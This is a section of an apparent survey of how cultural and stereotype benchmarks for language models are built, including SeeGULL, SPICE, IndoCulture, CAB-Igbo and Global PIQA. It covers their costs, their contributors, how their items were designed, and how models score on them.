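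The stereotype "Indian, smelly" belongs in SeeGULL even though it is absent from SPICE, because people outside India know it and a chatbot could repeat it to anyone. A list for testing models used worldwide needs both the stereotypes outsiders hold about a group and those known within its country. But a user who relied on SeeGULL alone could mistake a North American view for one common in India.

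LACES combines the two tasks. Each participant rated an existing pair and could then add another attribute for the same nationality or another nationality for the same attribute. New pairs went straight into the rating pool, so other participants could confirm a volunteered stereotype, although most pairs had only one rating.

### Who the 655 respondents were

SPICE covers many kinds of groups, but all its respondents were students, and 92.5% were between 18 and 24. The team recruited through public colleges because these reserve places for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Even so, only 6% of respondents identified as Scheduled Caste and 4% as Scheduled Tribe, compared with 16.6% and 8.6% of the population in India's 2011 census.

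None of the survey sites was in Northeast India, although students elsewhere volunteered stereotypes about people from there, including that they are Chinese. The survey also asked for answers in English. Verma and colleagues' interviewers, who spoke to people in their own languages, noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive when translated into English. SPICE may therefore understate how harsh some stereotypes are. It may also miss stereotypes that only older or less educated people would mention.

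### What a stereotype cost

SPICE paid each participant 1,000 rupees for a survey that took half an hour or less. For the 655 valid responses, this comes to 655,000 rupees, or about 330 rupees for each of the 2,000 stereotypes. If the team also paid for rejected responses, the cost could be as high as 400 rupees per stereotype. Neither estimate includes the cost of coordinators or manual cleaning.

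SeeGULL's ratings cost $23,100. At roughly 82 rupees to the dollar, the approximate rate in 2023, the two compare as follows:

| | SeeGULL | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for ratings or responses | $23,100 | about $8,000 |
| Cost per stereotype | about $3 | about $4 |
| Cost per country | about $130 | about $8,000 |

SeeGULL and SPICE had similar costs per stereotype, even though language models wrote all of SeeGULL's candidates, because SeeGULL's money went to paying people to check them. If we count only the 1,171 pairs that all three raters recognized, SeeGULL's cost rises to about $20 each. SPICE had no such check. Three ratings per stereotype, at SeeGULL's average price of $0.50 per rating, would have added about $1.50 to the cost of each.

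SeeGULL and SPICE differ most in cost per country. Repeating SPICE in 178 countries at Indian rates would cost about $1.4 million in participant payments alone, and would require finding coordinators in every country.

### How the lists changed measured bias

Both teams used the two-sentence test on language models from 2018 to 2020. Jha and colleagues compared SeeGULL with older lists, including StereoSet, whose stereotypes came from people in the United States. They also tested random pairs of groups and attributes. These are the shares of cases in which the models wrongly said that one sentence followed from the other:

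| Model | Random pairs | StereoSet | SeeGULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 36.0% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| XLNet | 3.0% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| ELECTRA | 3.5% | 10.2% | 21.5% |

SeeGULL revealed much more stereotyping in XLNet and ELECTRA than StereoSet did. ELMo had by far the highest error rate of the three on SeeGULL, but it made the same mistake on 36% of random pairs, so most of its errors probably reflect a general weakness at the task rather than prejudice.

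The SPICE team added their regional stereotypes to the existing ones for India. The error rate rose in all four models they tested: from 9.1% to 11.5% in BART, from 6.2% to 10.7% in RoBERTa, from 7.5% to 16.0% in XLNet, and from 8.4% to 14.0% in ELECTRA. Since these are percentages, the models must have made the error more often on the new stereotypes than on the old ones. The team did not report results for random pairs, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to stereotyping.

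Error rates for caste were higher still, between 25% and 32%, but some of those items are doubtful. One is "Baniya, trader". Since *baniya* can simply mean "trader", a model might make the inference from the word's meaning.

More recent models still endorse some stereotypes from lists that communities helped to build. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 endorsed 22.0% of the Kenyan stereotypes in SAFARI when tested in English, Claude Opus 4.5 endorsed 28.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro endorsed 36.2%. For South Africa, the rates ranged from 4.5% to 16.0%.

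Ivetta and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 had a bias score of 0.41 on the human-written LACES list and 0.12 on the model-written SeeGULL list, where 0 means no bias. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.52 and 0.20. Part of the difference between the lists is probably due to cultural knowledge rather than bias. The test asked which country goes with an attribute, and many attributes in LACES are facts, such as *piscola*, a Chilean drink, and *sirtaki*, a Greek dance. Food and landmarks alone account for 29% of the list. A model that correctly chose Chile or Greece instead of "unknown" would have counted as biased.

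These results support using both kinds of list, but they don't show which one a builder with a limited budget should create first. In *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field still had no effective way to decide which collection method suits which context. Three of the four authors had worked on SeeGULL, and two of those three had also worked on SPICE. Comparing SeeGULL with SPICE can't settle the question because they differ in the groups they cover, their participants and the task those participants were given. A cleaner test would have language models propose stereotypes about the castes, religions and regions in SPICE, then have the same Indian raters judge both the models' stereotypes and those in SPICE.

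## Tests written by members of a single culture

SPICE's respondents could write down any stereotype they knew, but researchers had already chosen stereotypes as the subject. When outsiders decide what to ask, some questions make little sense to the people answering them. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, point out that BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found the same question about Northern Nigeria. People don't celebrate Thanksgiving in either place.

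Both teams had members of a culture write the questions as well as the answers. Two datasets from 2024 had already moved toward this approach.

### Local writers in Indonesia and a guessing game in India

*IndoCulture* (Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) used 22 writers chosen from 58 applicants, two for each of 11 Indonesian provinces. All had lived in their province for at least ten years. They were between 21 and 35 years old, and 19 had a university degree.

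The researchers set 12 topics and a quota for each subtopic. Every writer had to write, for example, three items on traditions before a wedding and two on inheritance. Within those limits, the writers decided what to ask. Each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. In one item from North Sumatra, the mothers of two coworkers have the same clan name, and the model has to choose whether the coworkers may marry, may marry on certain conditions, or may not marry.

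Each writer then answered the items written by the other writer from the same province, and could look things up. The team discarded the items that the partner got wrong, about 11% of them. After another round of editing, 2,429 of the original 3,162 items remained. The published human score is 100% because of this filter, and it does not measure how much a typical resident knows.

GPT-4, the best of 27 models, scored 75.9% when the prompt named the province and 69.1% when it named no place. About three-quarters of the items described customs specific to one province. The three models that Mahendra and colleagues examined most closely scored 12 to 13 points lower on these items than on the rest, so the local writers had evidently found customs that models were less likely to have learned.

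That advantage may not last. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) also covers 11 Indonesian provinces, with questions that require several steps of reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its human baseline by more than 10% in Indonesian.

*DOSA* (Seth, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) gave its 260 contributors more freedom, with no quotas for topics. It began with a survey in 18 Indian states that asked each person for five "social artifacts" that were important to their state's culture and widely known there. These could be foods, rituals, crafts, places or anything else.

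Six new people from each state then worked in pairs to play a guessing game based on the party game Taboo. One player gave up to five clues, without using synonyms, and the other had two guesses. The clues for *kolam*, a design that people in Tamil Nadu draw on the ground, mentioned a Tamil house, the area outside the door, and white powder. Models later had to guess the artifacts from the same clues.

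The survey had produced 267 artifacts, but the players said many of them were popular throughout India. When the researchers asked after the game what was missing, the players added 348 more. One player said the game reminded them of things they don't normally think of as distinctive. Playing the game first seems to be a good way to avoid a weakness of surveys like SPICE, which record only what comes to mind at the time.

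GPT-4 identified about 57% of the survey artifacts and 29% of the later ones. Part of this drop comes from the mix of states, since Assam supplied 56 of the later artifacts and GPT-4 did very badly on them. If each state had the same weight in both groups, GPT-4's score on the later artifacts would be about 35%. Seth and colleagues suggest that the later artifacts were more nuanced. The clues for the later artifacts may also have been worse, because no player had to guess an artifact from them.

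Later Indian datasets are much larger than *DOSA*. *DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) contains about 8,000 cultural concepts from 36 sub-regions, and *SANSKRITI* (2025) has more than 21,000 question-answer pairs covering every Indian state and union territory. *DOSA* averages only 34 artifacts per state, but its clues record how people describe them to someone from the same place.

### Rules for avoiding clichés

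Branco and colleagues wanted a test of Portuguese culture that avoided two common kinds of question. One kind invites generalizations, such as what young Spaniards drink in nightclubs. The other is about famous people and works of art, which every model has read about. They gave their writers 15 rules, in three groups:

- **Wording.** The question is short, factual and complete without further context, and can't be answered with yes or no. It has only one possible answer, which is correct and is a single item, not a list.
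- **Viewpoint.** The question is in European Portuguese, is specific to Portuguese culture, and avoids stereotypes and slang. Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer, which must rest on information at least three years old.
- **Power to separate models.** The question sounds like casual conversation, and doesn't mention Portugal or use proper names. People in other Portuguese-speaking countries would give a different answer. Ideally, ChatGPT and similar chatbots get it wrong.

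These are some of the examples that the writers received:

| Rule | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known to anyone who grew up in Portugal | Who was the first king? | Who founded the newspaper *Diário de Notícias*? |
| No mention of Portugal and no proper names | In what year did the republican revolution take place? | Which Portuguese city is known as the "Venice of Portugal"? |
| A single item as the answer | What is the capital of stone soup? | What are the main tourist attractions in our country? |

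The question about the revolution shows how the rules work together. Someone from Portugal would answer 1910, while a Brazilian might think of 1889, when Brazil became a republic. The question doesn't name either country, so a model's answer shows which one it defaults to.

Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions independently. The researchers deliberately did not define culture for them. A separate team removed duplicates and checked the rest against the rules, leaving 327 items. For comparison, the same team translated 232 BLEnD questions into Portuguese and supplied answers for Portugal.

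If the rules work, the new test should separate models trained further on Portuguese from the general models they started as. The researchers compared two such pairs, one with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 8 billion. They first gave the models only the question, then repeated the test with an instruction to assume a Portuguese context. In each cell, the specialized model's score comes first:

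| Models and prompt | New test | BLEnD questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, question only | 39.8% vs. 25.7% | 51.7% vs. 50.0% |
| 8 billion, question only | 11.3% vs. 9.8% | 41.8% vs. 40.5% |
| 70 billion, Portuguese context | 60.9% vs. 63.3% | 53.5% vs. 51.3% |
| 8 billion, Portuguese context | 38.5% vs. 40.4% | 42.7% vs. 44.0% |

When the models were given only the question, the new test separated the two larger models by 14.1 points, while the BLEnD questions separated them by 1.7 points. This is the main evidence for the rules, and it comes from one pair of models. Both tests were about equally poor at separating the smaller pair, with gaps of five questions on the new test and three on the BLEnD questions.

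In the bottom half of the table, where the models were told that the context was Portuguese, the general ones did slightly better than the specialized ones. The specialized 70-billion-parameter model's 14-point advantage therefore came mostly from assuming a Portuguese context by default, and not from knowing more Portuguese facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, went from 35.8% to 77.7% with the same instruction.

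Branco and colleagues treat an instruction that specifies Portugal as an artificial aid, because people there don't add "in Portugal" to their questions. Their argument is good when a chatbot serves only Portugal. But most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, so a general chatbot that assumes a Brazilian user will usually be right. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the test measures adaptation at least as much as coverage.

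The rule about chatbots may also have widened the gap, because writers who looked for questions that ChatGPT gets wrong favored questions that general models tend to get wrong. The BLEnD questions were not filtered this way.

The Portuguese rules also don't exclude encyclopedic facts, despite the criticism of other benchmarks for relying on them. For example, the first king and the year of the revolution are in any history of Portugal. *MSQA* (2026) also requires a single short answer that doesn't change over time, but takes its material from encyclopedias, official documents, media and online forums. Some of its questions could probably pass the Portuguese rules if someone removed the country's name.

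### Recognizing an answer and explaining it

Multiple-choice questions have a different weakness, since a model only has to recognize the right answer. Uzor and colleagues measured how much this matters with CAB-Igbo, a set of 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo, whose language has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. A native speaker and an Igbo linguist designed the questions. Native speakers checked every question, and the team revised or removed any that the checkers disagreed on.

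The questions cover food, festivals and religion, family, proverbs, etiquette, and funerals. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. Another asks for the lesson of a proverb in which a child hangs a bag only as high as their hand can reach.

Every question exists in English and Igbo, and in two formats. The multiple-choice version has three wrong options, each based on a particular misunderstanding, such as assuming Western individualism or substituting a Yoruba or Hausa custom. The open version is a form of thick evaluation because the model must explain the answer in two to four sentences.

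The researchers tested eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, including one trained specifically on African languages. A linguist who is a native Igbo speaker graded the open answers to 59 of the questions. Each model answered these questions in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and entirely in Igbo, giving 177 answers per model.

On those 59 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the correct option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. None of the other six models gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

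The multiple-choice questions were probably too easy, which would exaggerate this gap. Across the benchmark, seven of the eight models scored above 96% in English, including LLaMA 3 8B Lite, a small model that almost never explained an answer correctly. Some wrong options are easy to eliminate without knowing anything about the Igbo. For a proverb about sharing with the extended family before one's own household, one wrong option recommends strictly equal portions for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism". Applying CulturalBench's check for shortcuts, which picked an option without using the question, would show how often the options alone give away the answer.

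The linguist also graded the open answers severely, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy, with 1 for a partly accurate answer. The published averages imply that GPT-4o mini received 0 for 170 of its 177 answers and 1 for only three. Gemini received 0 for 129, 1 for two and 2 for 46. One might expect models that chose the right option so often to produce more than a few partly correct explanations.

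The linguist also scored each answer for the richness of its cultural detail, and this score always matched the accuracy score. Uzor and colleagues argue that detail built on a false premise has no value. That explains why a wrong answer would get 0 on both scales, but not why accurate answers also got matching scores. The linguist may have made one overall judgment of each answer.

An automated grader gave the answers an average of 0.57 for accuracy, while the linguist gave the same answers an average of 0.05. The researchers conclude that automated graders can't judge cultural accuracy. They may be right, but they had only one human grader, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and no score for Igbo speakers answering the same open questions. A second linguist and a few dozen answers from Igbo speakers would show how much of the difference was due to the first linguist's strictness.

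In a second, less dramatic comparison, Mahendra and colleagues asked models to explain their choices on 200 IndoCulture items. Llama 3 gave faulty explanations for 29% of the questions it had answered correctly, and GPT-4 for 34%. The models could still see the options, which made the task easier than CAB-Igbo's. Both studies support the claim that multiple-choice scores overstate understanding, but how much they overstate it depends heavily on the options and the grader.

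The models' weak Igbo doesn't explain their poor explanations. For six of the eight models, switching the question from English to Igbo did not significantly change accuracy, although most English scores were already so low that they could hardly fall. Gemini's average accuracy rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when both the question and the instructions were in Igbo. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the local language can help a model access local knowledge.

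CAB-Igbo is less successful at testing variation among the Igbo. The researchers prompted the models to answer as someone from Imo or Ebonyi, two Igbo states with different dialects, and accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points. But the correct option was the same for both states, so the scores could not measure knowledge of the differences between them.

### What residents name and what models mention

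The Portuguese rules are based on the assumption that touristic questions reflect an outsider's view. *Cultural Authenticity* makes a similar assumption about language models. It compares what residents of nine countries consider important in their culture with the content of models' descriptions of those countries.

The residents' answers come from a larger survey reported in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026). Between 302 and 529 people in each of the nine countries wrote, in their own words, which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. An AI model then sorted the answers into categories. On average, architecture and physical places made up 45% of the mentions, customs 14% and food 7%.

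The researchers ran 85 prompts about each country five times each on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and recorded which of 11 categories appeared in each response. The models covered the categories far more evenly than the residents did. GPT-4o and Claude matched residents less closely for countries culturally more distant from the United States, while Gemini showed no such trend.

The three models also departed from the residents' priorities in almost the same way, with correlations of about 0.97 between their errors. *Cultural Authenticity* interprets this as a shared "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for the way visitors focus on what is exotic and easy to consume.

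The scoring method could produce much of this result. Many prompts ask for everything the model knows about a country, which encourages a long answer that covers every category. An answer that mentions all 11 gives each category 9%. Two models that answer this way will have identical errors, even if one describes famous monuments and the other neighborhood shrines. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models share a tourist's view.

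The residents' answers fit that interpretation even less well. French respondents named the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, Italians named the Colosseum and the Tower of Pisa, and Germans named the Brandenburg Gate. These are touristic markers, and places made up a larger share of the residents' mentions than of the models'.

The wording of the question probably contributed, since "artifacts" came first and may have made people think of objects. Another question in the same survey asked people to choose the three most important identities from a list of 19 that included no landmarks. Across all 13 countries, 48% chose religion or tradition, 39% family and 36% nationality. In Italy, places made up half of the mentions in the open question, but 60% of respondents chose education from the list. How researchers ask thus greatly affects what residents seem to consider central.

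This is a problem for the Portuguese rules. A question about a famous landmark can't separate models that all know the answer, so it makes sense to leave it out of a test meant to rank them. But a test without such questions would omit much of what people name when asked about their culture, and its score would be a poor measure of how well a model knows the culture as a whole.

### Who writes the questions, and how long they last

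People with more education and better internet access are overrepresented in these projects. Respondents to the DOSA survey needed 12 years of schooling and good English, though its team used a platform that reaches poorer workers and recruited players from public universities and local charities. In the survey by van Liemt and colleagues, 80% of Japanese respondents were under 35, although they describe the sample as nationally representative.

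For the Portuguese test, nine students judged what everyone who grew up in Portugal should know. The study has no human score, so we don't know whether a 70-year-old or someone who left school early would know it too. Asking a few dozen such people would be cheap and would check the students' judgment directly.

When members of a small team check each other's work, they can also overlook assumptions they share. In IndoCulture, the two writers from each province checked each other's items, so they could easily present a custom from a district or religion they shared as the custom of the whole province. Some writers did not finish, and the team couldn't find replacements. East Nusa Tenggara has 103 items, compared with 299 for West Sumatra.

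As in CulturalBench, questions written separately may differ in difficulty, so scores on these tests can't show which cultures a model knows best. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose 97.2% of the correct options on the Igbo sample, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.8% on the Portuguese test without the instruction about context. These results don't show that Gemini models know Igbo culture better than Portuguese culture. The same caution applies within IndoCulture, where GPT-4 scored 89.4% on items specific to Bali and 63.4% on those specific to East Java. Bali's fame may explain the gap, but so may a difference in difficulty, since different pairs of writers produced the two sets.

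The questions tend not to change after they are written. The IndoCulture items date from 2023, but *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* still called IndoCulture the most comprehensive benchmark of its kind in January 2026.

Other teams try to choose facts that won't go out of date. *MSQA* accepts only unchanging facts established by the end of 2023, and the Portuguese rules exclude anything that depends on information less than three years old. This reduces the need for updates but also keeps out recent changes in how people live. Some answers can still go out of date, such as the number of World Cups the national soccer team has won, which is the answer to one of the approved Portuguese examples and could change every four years.

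Branco and colleagues share their questions only on request, to keep them out of models' training data. Uzor and colleagues plan to release CAB-Igbo publicly, which gives up that protection but makes it easier for Igbo speakers to find and correct mistakes.

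## Many local authors and one format: Global PIQA

The Portuguese and Igbo tests each drew on a team that knew one culture well. *Global PIQA* applies this approach to more than a hundred languages, with local authors writing for each language in a format simple enough for all of them. Chang and Arnett (2025) coordinated more than 350 contributors from over 65 countries, most of them language technology researchers.

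The format comes from PIQA, an earlier English test of physical common sense. Each item has a prompt and two possible solutions, one of them correct. An item translated from Kannada, a language of southern India, asks what happens to an *akki rotti* (a rice-flour flatbread) left for a long time on a hot *tava* (a griddle). The options are that it hardens, which is correct, and that it softens.

### Co-authorship as payment

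The organizers offered contributors co-authorship of the article instead of money. They announced the project in June 2025 through mailing lists, social media and research communities, including Masakhane, a network for African languages. They also wrote directly to people who had built datasets for languages that were still missing. Contributors had until mid-September to write at least 100 items, a minimum the organizers chose to require some thought without putting people off.

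The guidelines required the correct solution to depend on the physical properties of objects and to be something an average native speaker would likely know. The two solutions were supposed to be as similar as possible, and the wrong one could not be absurd. The organizers encouraged items about local food, customs, religion and folklore, but did not require them. The call for contributions from MRL (2025), the research workshop behind the project, included a sample item with no local content. It was about whether a light metal cup that falls off a counter will shatter or bounce.

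Contributors otherwise chose their own methods. One group spent a month adapting sentences heard from family and friends. Another read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. A Tagalog author drew on fishing and cooking in a farming town.

Chang and Arnett argue that researchers have more reason than paid annotators to write good items, because they get credit for the work and many need a benchmark in their own language. This is plausible, but a publication matters much more to a doctoral student than to a farmer or a retired cook, so rewarding contributors with credit affects whose everyday life ends up in the benchmark. Chang and Arnett acknowledge that the items are snapshots from their authors and may not represent whole cultures. For example, the two people who wrote the Albanian items live mainly outside the Albanian-speaking region, and one Brazilian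 author's items lean toward the south of Brazil.

Contributors receive authorship in return for their work, so the rules of academic publishing also affect who can take part. Some contributors to an earlier version worked at institutions under US sanctions. When major machine-learning venues clarified that they could not review work with such co-authors, Chang and Arnett removed those contributors and redid the benchmark without their data.

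### From 29,100 items to 100 per language

Contributors submitted about 31,000 items, and the organizers dropped about 2,000 that were too easy or did not fit the task. Of the remaining 29,100, Hindi and Yoruba had about 1,400 each, while many languages had barely 100. To give every variety equal weight, the organizers selected 100 items for each of 136 language varieties, or 13,600 in total. A variety can be a language, a dialect, or a language in a particular script.

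Where a language had items to spare, they first removed those whose two solutions differed greatly in length, because some models favor shorter text. They also removed items that shared more than half of their distinctive words with another item. From the rest, they chose "culturally specific" items first. An item counted as specific if it met at least one of three criteria:

1. It contains a word that does not translate well into English, such as the name of a dish or a local brand.
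2. It describes a particular holiday, tradition, saying or piece of folklore.
3. Its correct solution probably varies by region, as with traffic rules or social norms.

By these criteria, 59.9% of the selected items are culturally specific, compared with 40.8% before selection. The equal sizes reduced depth, since the official set leaves out about 93% of the Hindi and Yoruba items. The full collection is public, so a researcher interested in Yoruba can still use all the Yoruba items.

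The 59.9% figure is rough because one of the lead authors, a native English speaker, labeled the items from machine translations and leaned toward "specific" in doubtful cases. The Kannada item was labeled specific because *akki rotti* has no English equivalent, yet someone who has never heard of the dish could guess that food left on a hot surface hardens. Chang and Arnett say that many items labeled specific can be answered from context in this way.

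The share also varies between languages, from 3% for Canadian French and 13% for English to 100% for Amharic, Korean and Tamil. The definition puts English at a disadvantage, because an English word can't fail to translate into English. Some other low figures come from how people wrote the items. One group adapted questions from Indian exam-preparation books and translated them into 12 languages, including Punjabi and Nagamese. Only 17% of the selected items in each of those two languages are specific. The 136 varieties are therefore not all independent accounts of everyday life.

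### How many model-written drafts survived

In the first version of Global PIQA, from October 2025, 116 of the 132 groups drafted their items by hand. The other 16 had language models produce drafts, which people then filtered and edited. Two of these groups reported how much they kept:

| Group | Model | Share of drafts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| Japanese | ChatGPT | 22.0% (66 of 300) |

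At these rates, a team would have to read between 450 and 700 drafts to get 100 usable items. The Japanese group also had ChatGPT translate items from the English PIQA and replace details with Japanese ones, but this was only slightly more productive, with 35 of 145 items passing.

These figures reflect more than the quality of the drafts, since the Indonesian group also removed near-duplicates. They come from only two groups, and newer models may write better drafts. But other contributors had similar experiences. A group working on Tamil found the models' drafts "consistently inadequate", and one working on Azerbaijani used none of them. In the official set, only 4.1% of items began as model drafts, partly because the organizers chose human-written items first when they had enough.

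Reusing existing text could be just as wasteful. A Korean group collected questions from a popular question-and-answer site and used three language models to find suitable ones. Less than 1% of the questions passed all three, and native speakers then had to revise and check those.

### Why translated questions are also needed

On the locally written items, the best score by any model was 100% for Finnish and 70% for Sundanese, a language of western Java. Models may be worse at Sundanese or know less about Sundanese life, but the Sundanese items may also be harder or contain more mistakes. Only 6% of these items are labeled specific, so missing cultural knowledge is probably not the main cause. The scores alone don't show which of the other explanations is right.

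For this reason, Chang and Arnett added a parallel set with the same questions in every language. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions with four options each, a version of Google's Gemini translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. The final set has 103 questions in 131 language varieties, which do not include Sundanese.

Even questions about the physical world were sometimes hard or impossible to translate. The organizers dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no terms for north, south, east or west, so its version has only 101 questions. The Urhobo translator had to borrow words for blue and yellow.

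The parallel set covers the same subject matter in every language, so a low score on it is much better evidence that a model is weak in a language. But its writers deliberately left out local foods and customs to make the questions translatable. The set therefore can't show whether a model knows how the speakers of a language live. And, as with BLEnD's shared questions, people from elsewhere decided what to ask.

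Chang and Arnett suggest using the two sets together. If a model does well on the translated questions but poorly on the local ones, it may understand the language but lack cultural knowledge. These are the best scores that any model achieved in four languages:

| Language | Translated questions | Local items |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
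| Isoko | 60% | 96% |

Chang and Arnett interpret the drops for Lingala and Malagasy as signs of weaker cultural knowledge. The margin of error for 100 items is too small to explain the drops. They are also larger than they look, because guessing earns 25% on the translated questions and 50% on the local items. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, Lingala falls from 89 to 44.

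The results for Isoko, another Nigerian language, make this interpretation less certain. On the same scale, the Isoko score rises from 47 to 92. A model that has trouble understanding Isoko is unlikely to answer questions about Isoko life almost perfectly when asked in Isoko. More likely, the local items are easier or their wording gives away the answers. If the choice of items can raise one language's score by this much, it could also have lowered Lingala's.

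Mistakes in the items could lower a score too. When contributors reviewed the selected items, they changed 7.3% of them, and the Malayalam authors replaced 22 that made no sense. Native speakers averaged about 95% on the local items, but these tests covered only 12 varieties and none of the languages in the table. Asking a few Lingala speakers to answer the Lingala items would take little work and would show whether low scores come from the models or the items.

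In *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) tried to make questions comparable without removing their cultural content. They wrote 100 templates, each designed to require a certain type of reasoning, with blanks for things such as a person or a food. In each of 20 countries, two paid native speakers filled in the blanks with local content, wrote four answer options in English, and translated the result into the local language. Three other native speakers then answered every question, and all three chose the same option 90.9% of the time on average.

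This design allows a direct comparison of scores in two languages on the same cultural content. On the multiple-choice questions, commercial models that reason before answering scored 1.3 points lower in the local language than in English. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored 6.8 points lower. Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because a template's difficulty can depend on what fills its blanks.

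Macaron applies 100 templates to 20 countries, which could produce 2,000 questions, and it has 1,977 of them. The templates worked almost everywhere because Elsetohy and colleagues had removed those that did not carry over between cultures. Macaron therefore misses customs unique to one place, as BLEnD does.

### What an average above 90% hides

In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on Global PIQA's local items, at 91.7%. In the May 2026 version, some commercial models average above 90% on both the local and the translated items. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, scores 84.9% on the local items and 82.4% on the translated ones.

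On the translated questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scores 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye, which is barely better than guessing. That is a gap of 68 points, and the other six commercial models tested have gaps of 66 to 79 points between their best and worst languages. Such a failure has little effect on an average over 131 varieties, since raising the Ekpeye score from 32% to 98% would increase the average by only half a point.

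Regional averages can hide just as much variation between languages. The only languages in which no model reaches 80% on the translated questions are Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo, all spoken in Nigeria. Yet the best scores for Nigeria's three largest languages are 99% in Hausa, 95% in Igbo and 93% in Yoruba. A single average for Nigeria or Africa would describe none of these groups of speakers well.

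The average also depends on which languages volunteers contributed. About half of the varieties in Global PIQA are Indo-European. Serbian and its Torlak dialect account for four entries because each appears in two scripts. Global PIQA includes no Indigenous languages from North or South America, only forms of English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Adding 20 more European dialects would probably raise the average even if no model improved.

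### Harder questions: CulturALL and MSQA

Global PIQA tests what an average speaker knows. Two later benchmarks, CulturALL and MSQA, cover fewer languages with harder questions. CulturALL (April 2026) has 2,610 items in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. Its questions describe practical situations, and the model usually has to infer the culture. For example, to answer a question in Chinese about flowers, the model must work out which festival falls in late August and what different flowers would mean on that occasion.

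CulturALL's 15 volunteers could not cover 51 places from experience alone. They also adapted ideas from one another's items, while GPT-4o rewrote questions from earlier datasets and drafted new ones from social media. For the social media items, the team mainly searched Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform, combining country names with topics in Chinese. GPT-4o translated the 3,518 resulting pages into each country's main language before drafting questions. An item about Kazakhstan may therefore be in Kazakh but reflect what Chinese speakers, perhaps often visitors, post about the country.

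The team then made easy items harder. If at least two of three test models answered an item correctly, a volunteer could replace a familiar name with an obscure one, add conditions, or combine two facts in one question. Reviewers accepted 75.0% of the resulting items, revised 8.1% and rejected 16.9%. Most languages had only one volunteer, so colleagues reviewing their items presumably had to rely on the English translations.

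Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on CulturALL, scoring 44.48% with web search and 37.89% without it. The models tested date from 2025. The scores are low partly by design, because the team removed every item that all 15 of its model configurations answered correctly. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would fail on ordinary requests of this kind.

Gemini's score on CulturALL with web search fell by 8.08 points when the team gave it the English translations. *CulturALL* suggests that translation loses cultural nuance. A simpler explanation is that the original language was often the best clue to the country. Such clues can matter a lot, since models did far better on the Portuguese test once they knew that the context was Portugal.

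*MSQA* (July 2026) has 1,064 short-answer questions in 11 languages, with 80 to 151 in each. Native speakers looked for facts in sources in their own language and had to cite at least one source for every answer. Other reviewers, who were native speakers or had an advanced language certificate, then checked the question and looked for further sources. A search found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a model could rarely have found the answers in English.

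Local sources can contain facts that many local people don't know. One Malay question asks how many times mourners strike a gong at the end of a funeral among the Murut Kolor, and a French one asks for a particular article of the social security code. Many Malaysians and French people presumably could not answer these questions. MSQA is therefore better at testing whether models have learned from specialized local writing than whether they know what is common knowledge in a population.

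MSQA ranks models by a score that combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 68.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6. The Thai and Portuguese sets are easier than the Japanese one, so scores in different languages are not directly comparable, as with Global PIQA's local items.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but only 11.3 in Chinese. *MSQA* treats this as a collapse in cultural coverage, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9 on the same Chinese questions, and the newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge. The scoring penalizes models for not giving a definite answer, and Opus 4.7 gave none on 38.8% of questions across all languages, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. When it did answer, Opus 4.7 was right 64.5% of the time, second only to Gemini.

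This caution is useful because, in a separate test of confidence, most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. Web search was not a reliable fix either, since it raised GPT-5.2's score by four or five points but did not improve DeepSeek-V3.2's. Opus 4.7 ranks seventh on MSQA, but it answered only 21.7% of questions incorrectly, the lowest share of the 21 models. Someone who needs to know how to behave at a funeral might reasonably prefer it to a higher-ranked model that guesses.

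## Automatic collection with human work reserved for the gaps: SCALE and SEA-VL

Global PIQA's contributors wrote nearly all of its items by hand. SCALE and SEA-VL instead collect most of their material automatically and reserve human work for what software is likely to miss or get wrong. How well this works depends on the rule for choosing what people look at.

### Clothing in SCALE, step by step

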